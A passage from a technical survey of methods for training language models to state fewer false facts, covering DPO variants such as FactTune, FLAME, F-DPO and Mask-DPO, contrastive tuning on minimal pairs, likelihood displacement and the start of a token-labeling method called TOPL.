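Filtering is also imprecise for long answers, which usually mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on facts it was likely to know, accuracy on short questions rose on all four datasets, but the score on LongFact, a test of long answers, fell from 64.5 to 63.1. The drop may be partly because they had to estimate familiarity for long answers from the popularity of Wikipedia pages. Training the model on answers it wrote itself avoids new facts but teaches it its own mistakes, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 64.1% to 53.9%. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) instead splits answers into parts and trains the model to write only those it can reliably get right. This keeps the familiar parts of a long answer in the training data without changing the loss, but the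 model learns to omit the rest.

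## Preferring the more accurate of two responses

Preference training can make a model more accurate without teaching it new facts. The model generates several answers to a question, a checker scores their accuracy, and training makes the more accurate answers more likely relative to the less accurate ones. The usual training loss is direct preference optimization (DPO).

### The DPO loss

Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one. A frozen copy of the model from before training serves as the reference, $p_{\text{ref}}$. For one pair, the loss is

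$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The first logarithm in $m$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, the margin $m$, is positive if the preferred answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected answer's. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, which DPO treats as the probability that a judge would choose $y_w$ over $y_l$. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the reference before the gradient of the loss becomes negligible.

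Suppose the two answers are the true Curie sentence and its false copy, and training changes only the probability of the year. The reference model gives "1903" a probability of 30% and "1905" a probability of 60%. At the start, $m$ is zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If training swaps the two probabilities, the true sentence becomes twice as probable and the false one becomes half as probable. The margin $m$ is then $\ln 2 - \ln 0.5$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid is 0.535 and the loss is 0.626.

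The loss has barely fallen, although the model now assigns a higher probability to the true year than to the false one. Each training step raises $\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with the same weight, $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta m))$. The factor in brackets starts at 0.5 and is still 0.465 after the swap. It reaches 0.25 only when the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 59,000. The loss depends only on this relative change, so it would also be 0.626 if the true sentence became half as probable and the false one an eighth as probable.

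In a longer answer, training gives every token the same weight, so it reinforces any errors in the preferred answer and discourages any true statements in the rejected one.

### Pairs from a model's own answers

Most later work starts from FactTune, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. The researchers scored every response, compared every pair of responses to the same prompt, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave about 13,000 pairs for each task, minus ties.

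Two scores were tried: a reference-based score, FActScore, which relies on Wikipedia, and a reference-free score, which uses the model's own confidence. For the reference-free score, GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a response into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. The response's score is the average over its claims.

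In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out that the second score does not depend on the claim's content. If 16 of the 20 answers give 1903 as the year of Curie's prize, a claim that gives 1905 also scores 0.8. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, so it is useful only if most claims match the model's usual answer.

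These are the results for Llama-2 7B, with facts counted per answer:

| Version | Biographies: correct / false facts | Error rate | Medical answers: correct / false facts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 36.4% |
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia score | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7% |
| FactTune, confidence score | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6% |

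The paper's best-known figures, cuts of 58% and 40% in the error rate, come from comparing the Wikipedia version with Llama-2-chat, Meta's general assistant. SFT is the fairer baseline because FactTune builds on it. Compared with SFT, the Wikipedia version's biographies had about five more correct facts and three fewer false ones, so the model did not become more accurate by saying less. The confidence-score version made fewer errors but did not add correct facts. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia version to Llama-2-chat, the error rate fell only to 16.9% on biographies and 31.8% on medical answers.

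FActScore was used both to choose the pairs and to grade the results, but human checkers confirmed the improvement. They put the accuracy of the Llama-1 biographies at 58.2% after SFT and 84.6% after FactTune. For medical answers, the figures were 66.2% and 83.8%.

All of these tests used the same kinds of prompts as the training. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama models on pairs of biographies, using DPO and four related methods, and also tested them on other tasks. The biographies generally improved, but Llama-3-8B's answers to open-ended questions improved very little, and its results on short factual questions and questions with false premises got worse.

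To find out why, Yuan and colleagues counted the tokens that the model ranked differently after training. Open-ended answers had less than a third as many of these tokens as biographies, so they concluded that training had changed the model too little outside the subject it was trained on. That fits the small gain on open-ended questions, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell on the other two sets, which this comparison did not cover.

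To fix this, they added 2,063 pairs about single facts. They repeatedly asked the model whether a statement taken from a biography was true, and if its answers disagreed, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Adding these pairs improved results by an average of 3.45% across biographies and the other tasks.

### Accurate answers that are still useful

An assistant must also be helpful, and judges of helpfulness tend to prefer long answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 70B with DPO on pairs of responses ranked by how well they followed instructions. In the biographies the model wrote, the average number of correct facts rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but the average number of false ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

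FLAME prompts the model to identify instructions that call for facts. For those instructions, it uses the model's own answers as SFT targets and adds DPO pairs ranked by the share of correct facts, alongside the usual pairs ranked by helpfulness. The resulting biographies averaged 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 false ones, and their FActScore was 47.9, compared with 42.3 for the standard procedure. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so they seemed no less helpful.

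Amatya and colleagues reproduced only part of this. In their 70B version, FLAME's lead in FActScore was 2.6 points instead of 5.6, and the judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time. They had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a retired judge, which may account for some of the difference. On their common benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, FLAME's DPO stage hardly changed the precision of biographies (33.4% before, 33.8% after), and the model without FLAME training scored 35.1%. They did not test FactTune.

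Pairs ranked by accuracy also tend to favour short answers, because leaving out false statements makes an answer shorter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* therefore pairs only answers of similar length, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does, and requires their precision to differ by more than ten points.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) rewards detail directly. Instead of pairs, it uses KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only a label of good or bad for each text. An answer counts as good if its $F_1@100$ is above 0.75, which requires many supported claims. A second loss applies the same idea to single sentences, which count as good only if the evidence supports every claim in them.

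This training doubled the output of Gemma-2B, a small open model, from 66.8 to 135.1 claims per answer, while precision rose slightly from 77.4% to 79.6%. The number of unsupported claims per answer must therefore have risen from about 15 to 28. In a single round of training, leaving out the sentence labels lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. The method also depends on mixing in general preference data. Without that data, the model repeated itself and training did not improve $F_1@100$. When Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma-2B without it, the score fell by 2.6 points.

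Chen and colleagues' 2025 method needs no outside checker. The model writes 30 answers to each question, and a small program groups sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence adds a point to its answer's score if it has at least one match and subtracts a point if it has none. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answers with the highest scores over those with the lowest.

Because the score is a sum, long answers score higher if most sentences have a match, and short ones score higher if many do not. Llama-3-8B, whose sentences matched more often, wrote more claims after training and became slightly more precise, rising from 79.8% to 82.1% on LongFact. Phi-3 mini's precision rose more, from 78.0% to 84.6%, but its answers shrank from 90 claims to 71, so it lost roughly ten correct claims per answer. Averaged over both models and two datasets, the method's precision was 1.95 points higher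 than that of FactAlign, which uses Wikipedia.

### When the preferred answer is the false one

General preference data contains pairs in which a judge preferred a confident false answer to a plain true one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in an existing preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. Its method, F-DPO, swaps the preferred and rejected answers if only the preferred one is hallucinated. For every pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer, it also subtracts $\lambda$ from the margin $m$ in the loss.

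The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $1-\sigma$ would then start at almost 1 instead of 0.5 and stay there until the margin came close to 100, so the push on these pairs hardly weakens during training.

Plain DPO on the unswapped pairs raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models tested. F-DPO produced a lower rate than plain DPO for all seven, and a lower rate than the original model for all but Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. The largest drop was for Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.0% with plain DPO, 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the changed margin alone, and 0.8% with both.

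GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and also graded these answers, so the rates may overstate the method's benefit. A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, gives some independent support. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

### How Mask-DPO leaves sentences out

F-DPO still gives one verdict to a whole answer. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, instead use the label on each sentence to decide whether it should count. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so each logarithm in the DPO margin can be expanded:

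$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_i r(s_i), \qquad r(s_i) = \log\frac{p_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{p_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})},$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $s_{<i}$ the sentences before it. Plain DPO raises $r$ for all sentences of the preferred answer and lowers it for all sentences of the rejected one. Mask-DPO removes the terms that push in the wrong direction:

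$$L_{\text{Mask}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{i \in C_w} r(s_i) - \beta\sum_{j \in F_l} r(s_j)\right).$$

Here $C_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the preferred answer and $F_l$ the set of false sentences in the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer has four correct sentences and one false one, and the rejected answer has two correct and three false. Plain DPO uses all ten sentences, so it trains the model toward the false sentence in the preferred answer and away from the two correct ones in the rejected answer. Mask-DPO masks those three and trains on the other seven. The model still reads the masked sentences as context for later ones, but they add no terms to the loss.

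The labels come from ANAH-v2, the sentence annotator described earlier. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. For each question, Gu and colleagues paired the answers with the largest and smallest shares of hallucination-free sentences. The model never receives the reference documents behind the labels, so the labels serve as a proxy for factuality.

Mask-DPO labels whole sentences, so it still penalizes the correct words around a wrong year. The loss would work equally well with labels on phrases, which the researchers expect would improve the results, but they had no annotator that could supply such labels.

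### What the masks add

The main test had 177 questions on topics absent from the training data. FactTune in this table is the researchers' own version, trained on the same base model. The last column gives the number of facts per answer, as counted by FActScore.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentences free of hallucination (ANAH-v2) | FActScore | Correct / false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19% | 19.43% | 5.95 / 21.29 |
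| FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% | 7.45 / 23.08 |
| Plain DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 68.44% | 23.43% | 5.71 / 18.98 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% | 5.90 / 18.59 |

The masks add 9.1 points on ANAH-v2, which also supplied the training labels, but only 2.1 on FActScore. A similar gap appears when the labels are switched. FactTune and the plain DPO model in the table differ mainly in which tool chose the pairs, and choosing them with ANAH-v2 adds 11.6 points on ANAH-v2 but 0.8 on FActScore. Gu and colleagues argue that the model has not seriously overfitted to its grader, because both scores rank the methods in the same order. The shared ranking supports their argument, but the gains differ so much in size that the ANAH-v2 figures probably overstate the improvement.

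Part of the gap may arise because ANAH-v2 counts sentences without facts as free of hallucination. After Mask-DPO, the number of hallucination-free sentences in the whole test rose from 461 to 548, but the number of correct facts per answer did not change. Some of the extra sentences may therefore contain nothing that can be checked. In the paper's sample answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the trained model's answer ends with the hope that the reader now understands what a hei-tiki is. This sentence would raise the score, and Mask-DPO would make it more likely if it appeared in a preferred answer.

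The effects on other abilities were mixed. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 47.7% on MATH but rose from 26.8% to 31.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Scores on one other mathematics test and two programming tests each changed by less than 2.5 points.

### More accurate biographies with fewer facts

Mask-DPO's training data contained no requests for biographies, but its FActScore on 183 of them rose from 30.29% to 39.39%, close to the score of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The fact counts give a less flattering comparison:

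| Model | FActScore | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.29% | 16.83 | 31.57 |
| FactTune | 37.97% | 15.93 | 23.97 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.39% | 12.16 | 15.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.47% | 23.58 | 31.59 |

After Mask-DPO, the average biography had 21 fewer facts, a drop of 43%. Correct facts fell by 4.7 and false ones by 16.3, so the score rose because the biographies made fewer claims. The cuts fell mostly on errors, which made up about 65% of the original facts but 78% of the net reduction. If the model had shortened its biographies without regard to truth, the remaining 27 facts would have included about 9.5 correct ones instead of 12.2.

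Scores that also count recall barely change. $F_1@20$, calculated from these averages, rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and $F_1@30$ falls from 0.43 to 0.42. FactTune's score is only 1.4 points lower than Mask-DPO's, and its biographies have nearly four more correct facts. The 70B model's score is similar to Mask-DPO's, with almost twice as many correct facts.

### Who wrote the pairs

Mask-DPO normally trains a model on pairs of answers that the model wrote itself. Gu and colleagues tried two alternatives. In one, a different model, InternLM2-7B, wrote both answers. In the other, Llama wrote both, but had the reference document in its prompt when it wrote the preferred answer. Lin and colleagues had run a similar experiment on biographies with Llama-2 7B, in which a version of the model that could look up documents wrote the preferred answers.

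| Experiment and score | Source of preferred / rejected answers | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-DPO, ANAH-v2 | own / own | 49.2 | 77.5 |
| Mask-DPO, ANAH-v2 | InternLM / InternLM | 49.2 | 59.4 |
| Mask-DPO, ANAH-v2 | own with document / own | 49.2 | 39.4 |
| FLAME pilot, FActScore | own / own | 37.9 | 41.6 |
| FLAME pilot, FActScore | own with documents / own | 35.7 | 23.5 |

The pairs whose preferred answers were written with documents did the most harm. In the pilot, these biographies had a FActScore of 55.4, but after DPO on them the model's own biographies averaged 34.9 false facts, up from 23.7. Lin and colleagues think the documents introduced facts the model did not know, which would fit the SFT experiments described earlier.

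DPO can also teach the model to write as if it had a document to draw on, though it has none when it answers a question. DPO rewards any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and the use of a document separates them more reliably than any particular fact does. In the Mask-DPO experiment, the model's answers to the 177 questions grew to 2,224 sentences, 61% of them hallucinated, compared with 709 sentences after training on its own pairs.

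### More topics or more questions

The 8,046 training questions cover 2,682 topics, with three questions on each. Gu and colleagues reduced the set either by dropping topics or by keeping every topic with fewer questions. These are the ANAH-v2 scores:

| Number of questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| 5,364 | 71.56% | 73.03% |
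| 8,046 | 77.53% | 77.53% |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics gave better results, by 4.0 points in the smallest set and 1.5 in the middle one. Both columns end with the same full dataset, so the faster rise that the researchers emphasize when adding topics follows from a lower starting score. Comparing scores within each row gives better evidence, though the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance.

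They propose that training helps on unseen topics because a model stores related topics close together, and correcting one also changes its neighbours. They used Llama's own internal representations to split the training topics into a half near the test topics and a half far from them. Training on the near half gave 73.4%, and training on the far half gave 68.9%. When they measured distance with other models' representations, the gap was less than one point, about the same as between two random halves. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places also suggest that training on one subject affects similar ones, although in those experiments it damaged what the model knew.

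The researchers also argue that Mask-DPO changes the model's knowledge, not just which answers it tends to give. They let each model write up to 256 answers to a question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 scored highest. The original model reached 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%, so extra attempts did not close the gap. But the original model's best answer out of 16 scored 73.4%, more than the trained model's 70.7% with a single attempt under the same sampling settings. Much of the improvement on a single attempt could therefore come from the model more often giving good answers that it could already write before training.

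## Contrasting a true text with a copy that has facts changed

In the DPO pairs described so far, the two answers differ in most of their words. The two texts of a minimal pair differ only in their facts, like the true Curie sentence and its false copy, so the model has no difference in length or style to learn. FAVA's tagged passages contain such pairs.

### Swapping names, verbs and numbers

Two early methods made false copies of reference summaries. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), which used news articles, first had annotators mark the errors in 600 summaries by two models. Names appeared in over 55% of the errors that garbled something in the article, so most of CLIFF's rules for making false copies change names. The table shows the rules applied to a summary about an emaciated owl found in Flintshire.

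| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap a name for another of the same type from the article | found emaciated in Bettisfield |
| Mask a name and let a language model refill it without seeing the article | found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Mask and refill a relation as well | found dead in London |
| Cut the summary before a name and let a summarizer finish it | found emaciated in Nottinghamshire, with a new ending |
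| Keep a model's own summary if it was unsure of a name or number | an injured golden owl in a Lancashire coal mine |

Only the first three rules give minimal pairs, or something close to them.

In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) worked on summaries of conversations. They randomly swapped nouns with each other in a reference summary, and verbs with each other. For numbers, they masked the figures and years in the conversation and had a model summarize what was left. They also masked and refilled names in the conversation, and deleted 30% of its sentences to produce summaries with missing information. Random swaps can produce nonsense that a model hardly needs to learn to avoid. For example, the Curie sentence might become "Physics shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Marie Curie".

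### A contrast between representations

Neither method compares the probabilities of the true and false words. Both compare vectors that represent whole summaries. Cao and Wang average the model's internal vectors over all tokens of a summary and pass the result through a small network. To get a second true text, they translate the reference into German and back. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of the two true texts and $N$ is the set of false ones, the loss is

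$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s(h_i,h_j)}}{e^{s(h_i,h_j)}+\sum_{k \in N} e^{s(h_i,h_k)}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way.

Suppose the true Curie sentence has a similarity of 0.90 to its paraphrase and 0.95 to the false copy, which shares more of its words. The loss is then 0.72. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.20, the loss falls to 0.40. This loss contains no token probabilities, so it affects what the model writes only indirectly. Both methods therefore add it to the ordinary SFT loss on the reference.

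Human judges compared summaries from the best version of Cao and Wang's method with those from plain SFT, using 100 articles from each of two collections. On XSum, they rated the method's summaries more faithful in 31.3% of cases and less faithful in 7.0%, but more informative in only 8.7% and less informative in 13.0%. On CNN/DailyMail, they favoured the method for both faithfulness and informativeness. The method also scored higher than unlikelihood training on an automatic measure of faithfulness in 23 of 28 comparisons that used the same false summaries. But the unlikelihood loss penalized every token of a false summary, including the correct ones, so these comparisons don't show whether the method would beat a penalty on only the changed words.

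Tang and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to the contrastive loss alone, because they added a second loss that trains the model to recognize who is speaking. With BART, a summarization model, the share of chat summaries that confused one person with another fell from 37% to 17%. Missing information also became less common, so the summaries did not improve by leaving things out. The researchers credit the second loss with much of the reduction, but they did not test the two losses separately. On 20 meeting transcripts, the results were mixed.

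The text used as the true example must be accurate. In *FACTPEGASUS*, Wan and Bansal (2022) therefore remove or replace names in the reference summary that the document doesn't support before they make false copies. They then compare each summary with the document rather than with other summaries, which is closer to the definition of faithfulness.

### Contrast on the tokens themselves

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Data Augmented Contrastive Tuning*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) applied the contrast directly to the false words and their true counterparts. They trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The image takes the place of the supplied document, so their results concern faithfulness to the image.

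Google's Gemini Vision Pro wrote correct descriptions of photographs using human annotations. The researchers then replaced objects, colours, actions and places with others that often occur in similar scenes but were absent from the photograph. For example, "a young man in a white shirt" became "a young woman in a black dress". Some replacements came from counts of which objects appear together in a large image collection, and others came from a language model. The researchers also reversed the answers to about 1,500 yes-or-no questions. This gave about 21,500 pairs of correct and altered texts, averaging eight changed phrases each.

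If $p_+$ is the probability of the true token and $p_-$ that of the false one, the loss for a single changed token is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}.$$

The loss is close to zero when the true token is much more probable than the false one, equals $\ln 2$ when the two are equally probable, and is greater than $\ln 2$ when the false token is more probable. The final version of the work, *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (2025), handles phrases of several tokens by multiplying the token probabilities within each phrase. The formula does not include unchanged words.

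When both tokens follow the same context, the loss depends only on the difference between their logits. A training step pushes the true token's logit up by $p_-/(p_+ + p_-)$ and the false token's down by the same amount. If the model gives the true token "1903" a probability of 30% and the false token "1905" 20%, the push is 0.4. If the false token is instead "1750", with a probability of 0.1%, the push is only 0.003. The loss therefore has little effect on errors the model is unlikely to make. The same is true of unlikelihood loss, but the contrastive loss also pushes up the true token.

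The method averages this loss over the changed phrases and adds a second term, weighted by $\alpha$, that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself. Like Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation term, this term is a KL divergence summed over tokens, but the tokens come from separate reference texts. The best reference texts came from the model's original instruction-tuning data. For the smallest model, $\alpha$ was 0.4. At 0.01, that model described a painting as "a house with a white house with a pink house" and kept repeating itself.

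The table compares the method with HA-DPO on LLaVA-v1.5 7B. HA-DPO applies ordinary DPO to whole descriptions. TextVQA, in the last column, tests general ability to read text in images.

| Training | Hallucination in descriptions | Objects in the image covered | F1 on yes-or-no questions | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 51.0% | 74.7 | 58.3 |
| HA-DPO | 38.2% | 49.8% | 78.1 | 56.7 |
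| Contrastive tuning | 41.4% | 53.0% | 83.4 | 58.2 |

HA-DPO removed slightly more hallucinations from descriptions, but its model covered fewer objects and lost some general ability. The two methods used different training data, so the loss function may not be the only reason for the difference.

The large gain on yes-or-no questions came from the inverted yes-or-no answers, not the changed phrases. Without those answers, F1 was 74.1, slightly below the original model's score. The original model answered "yes" to most questions, and a small number of inverted answers seems to have corrected that. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, F1 rose by 13.4 points, but hallucination in descriptions fell only from 47.2% to 45.4%.

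### The Curie pair under DPO

DPO can use a minimal pair without any change to its loss. The margin $m$ is a sum over tokens, and "Marie Curie shared the" has the same probability in both texts, so those terms cancel exactly. The signal starts at the year:

$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(1903 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(1903 \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(1905 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(1905 \mid c)} + R,$$

where $c$ is the shared beginning. If the tokenizer splits the year into "190" and a final digit, the signal starts at the digit. The remainder $R$ covers "Nobel Prize in Physics", which follows a different year in each text and so doesn't cancel exactly. Its effect should be small, because those words are almost certain after either year. In a longer text it could matter more. If both copies continued with "for research on radiation", DPO would make those words less likely after "1905". Contrastive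 tuning leaves $R$ out.

DPO also differs in the size of its updates, which depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, not on which year the model currently finds more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first step moves each of the two logits by 0.05, whether the false year is a plausible "1905" or an absurd "1750". DPO therefore trains as strongly against errors the model would never make as against likely ones.

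Token-level DPO (TDPO; Zeng et al., 2024) adds a KL constraint at each token to control how far the model drifts, but it still applies the preference to whole responses and does not mark the false words. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) goes further for models that take images, adding one term for the span that contains the answer and another for individual tokens.

### When the true token loses probability too

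Suppose DPO training lowers the probability of "1903" from 0.30 to 0.20 and that of "1905" from 0.20 to 0.05. The loss falls because the true year was 1.5 times as likely as the false one and is now four times as likely. But the model is now less likely to write the true year, and the total probability of all other continuations has risen from 0.50 to 0.75. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to an equally good continuation, such as "Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903". They call it catastrophic if it moves to a much worse one, such as "1911", the year of a prize that Curie did not share. The same can happen in contrastive tuning, because its loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

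Displacement, in which the true year loses probability, occurs because a model computes all its logits from one internal vector. Changing that vector to separate the true year from the false one also changes the logits of other tokens. If training changed only the logits of the two years, the true year would always gain probability.

An invented example with a single number in place of the vector shows how this can go wrong. Each token's logit is that number times a fixed weight: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then lowers the number, because "Never" has the larger weight. If the number falls by 1, the logit falls by 1 for "No" and by 2 for "Never", but rises by 1 for "Yes". "Yes" therefore gains on both of the other tokens, even though "No" gains on "Never" as intended. The example ignores that training can also change the weights.

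Razin and colleagues observed this in real models by training each one with DPO on a single prompt with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

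*LeanPO* (2025), which studies displacement in video models, lists three earlier explanations: too little model capacity, conflicting signals from different training examples, and a poor starting point after SFT. The experiments show that at least the last two are not necessary, because displacement occurred with only one example and in models that had skipped SFT. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers an explanation closer to the one above. One training step on a single pair also raised the probability of other responses that resembled the preferred one. Presumably, lowering the probability of a false text can also lower that of a true text that resembles it.

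### Are minimal pairs especially at risk?

Razin and colleagues derived a score, CHES, that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $S_+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and $S_-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_+, S_- \rangle - \lVert S_+ \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score means a greater risk. If two texts differ only in their last token, the sums are identical, because the model computes each vector before it reads the token at that position. The score is then zero, the highest possible value for two sums of equal length. By this measure, minimal pairs are risky.

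In the same study, the researchers also ranked ordinary preference data by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. This ranking did not predict displacement, and the preferred responses became more probable in almost every group. But such data probably contain few true minimal pairs, so neither result settles the question for the Curie pair.

The most serious damage occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two responses to every unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train them to refuse. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made them less likely to refuse at all, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

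Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The SFT term looks more suitable for factual minimal pairs because it directly raises the probability of "1903", while a filter against similar responses might discard most of the data.

Newer proposals change the optimization method. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a bilevel method, which nests one optimization problem inside another. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It argues that very similar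 pairs can be informative even where a loss based on their margin is unsuitable. If so, minimal pairs could still be useful for training.

### Artificial errors and real ones

The concern about FAVA's planted errors, that they may not resemble real ones, applies to minimal pairs too, and Cao and Wang acknowledge it for their edited references. Their results with the summarization model PEGASUS show how much this mattered, measured by QuestEval, the automatic faithfulness score used above:

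| False texts in training | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Summaries of other articles | 32.64 | 51.03 |
| References with swapped names | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| The model's own doubtful summaries | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Contrasting true summaries with copies that had names swapped brought most of the available gain on XSum, and slightly more gain than using real errors on CNN/DailyMail. Training on artificial errors therefore improved the model's own summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, however, using summaries of unrelated articles as the false examples worked almost as well, which suggests that the particular errors mattered little there.

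Training on Sarkar and colleagues' planted errors also reduced hallucination in free descriptions. It fell from 50.0% to 39.6% when a language model supplied the replacements, but only to 45.0% when the replacements were based on which objects appear together.

The evidence from video is less favourable. In *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried Sarkar and colleagues' method on a video model. F1 for objects in general descriptions barely changed, from 29.5 to 29.8, and accuracy on questions about hallucination fell from 83.7% to 80.4%. Their own method, SANTA, raised F1 to 39.7 and accuracy to 86.1%.

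SANTA gets its false captions from the model it is training. At each step, the model picks its most probable token, excluding the true objects and actions and any synonyms or broader terms for them. For the Curie sentence, a similar rule would exclude "1903" and use the model's next most probable year. These captions worked better than false captions written by GPT-4o, but most of SANTA's advantage came from other parts of the method, such as matching phrases to moving objects in the video. In a test that added the parts one at a time, the model's own false captions raised average F1 from 37.0 to 37.9 for objects and from 29.9 to 30.0 for actions.

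Other work on images also uses models' own errors. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), HA-DPO uses GPT-4 to correct a model's real descriptions, POVID both distorts images to provoke errors and inserts some itself, and TPR replaces parts of a description with alternatives the model generates. Two text-only methods from 2026 don't use minimal pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues label whole answers, while Li and colleagues find the smallest set of wrong tokens in a model's own answer and penalize only those. This keeps the errors realistic, but the model no longer has a matching true text from which to learn what to write instead.

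## Training a model to judge each word, then letting it write

Most of the losses described so far raise or lower the probability of particular words. Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL), which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a loss that doesn't include the probability of the next word. It trains a model to judge whether each token of a finished text is correct, then discards the part that outputs these judgments and uses the altered model to write. TOPL beat DPO and unlikelihood training on average in the comparison over 11 summarization datasets mentioned earlier. All the evidence for it concerns faithfulness to a supplied text.

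### From writer to judge and back

The training data comes from FAVA, the set of passages with planted errors. Each example is a document and a summary of it. Tokens in a planted error, such as "1905" in the false Curie sentence, are labeled 0, and all others are labeled 1.

The model reads the document and the summary, but only up to an intermediate layer. There a small added component, the head $h$, turns the hidden state $H_k$ (the vector that represents token $k$ at that layer) into one score, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability $p_k = \sigma(h(H_k))$ that the token is correct. With $z_k$ for the label and $n$ for the number of tokens in the summary, the loss is

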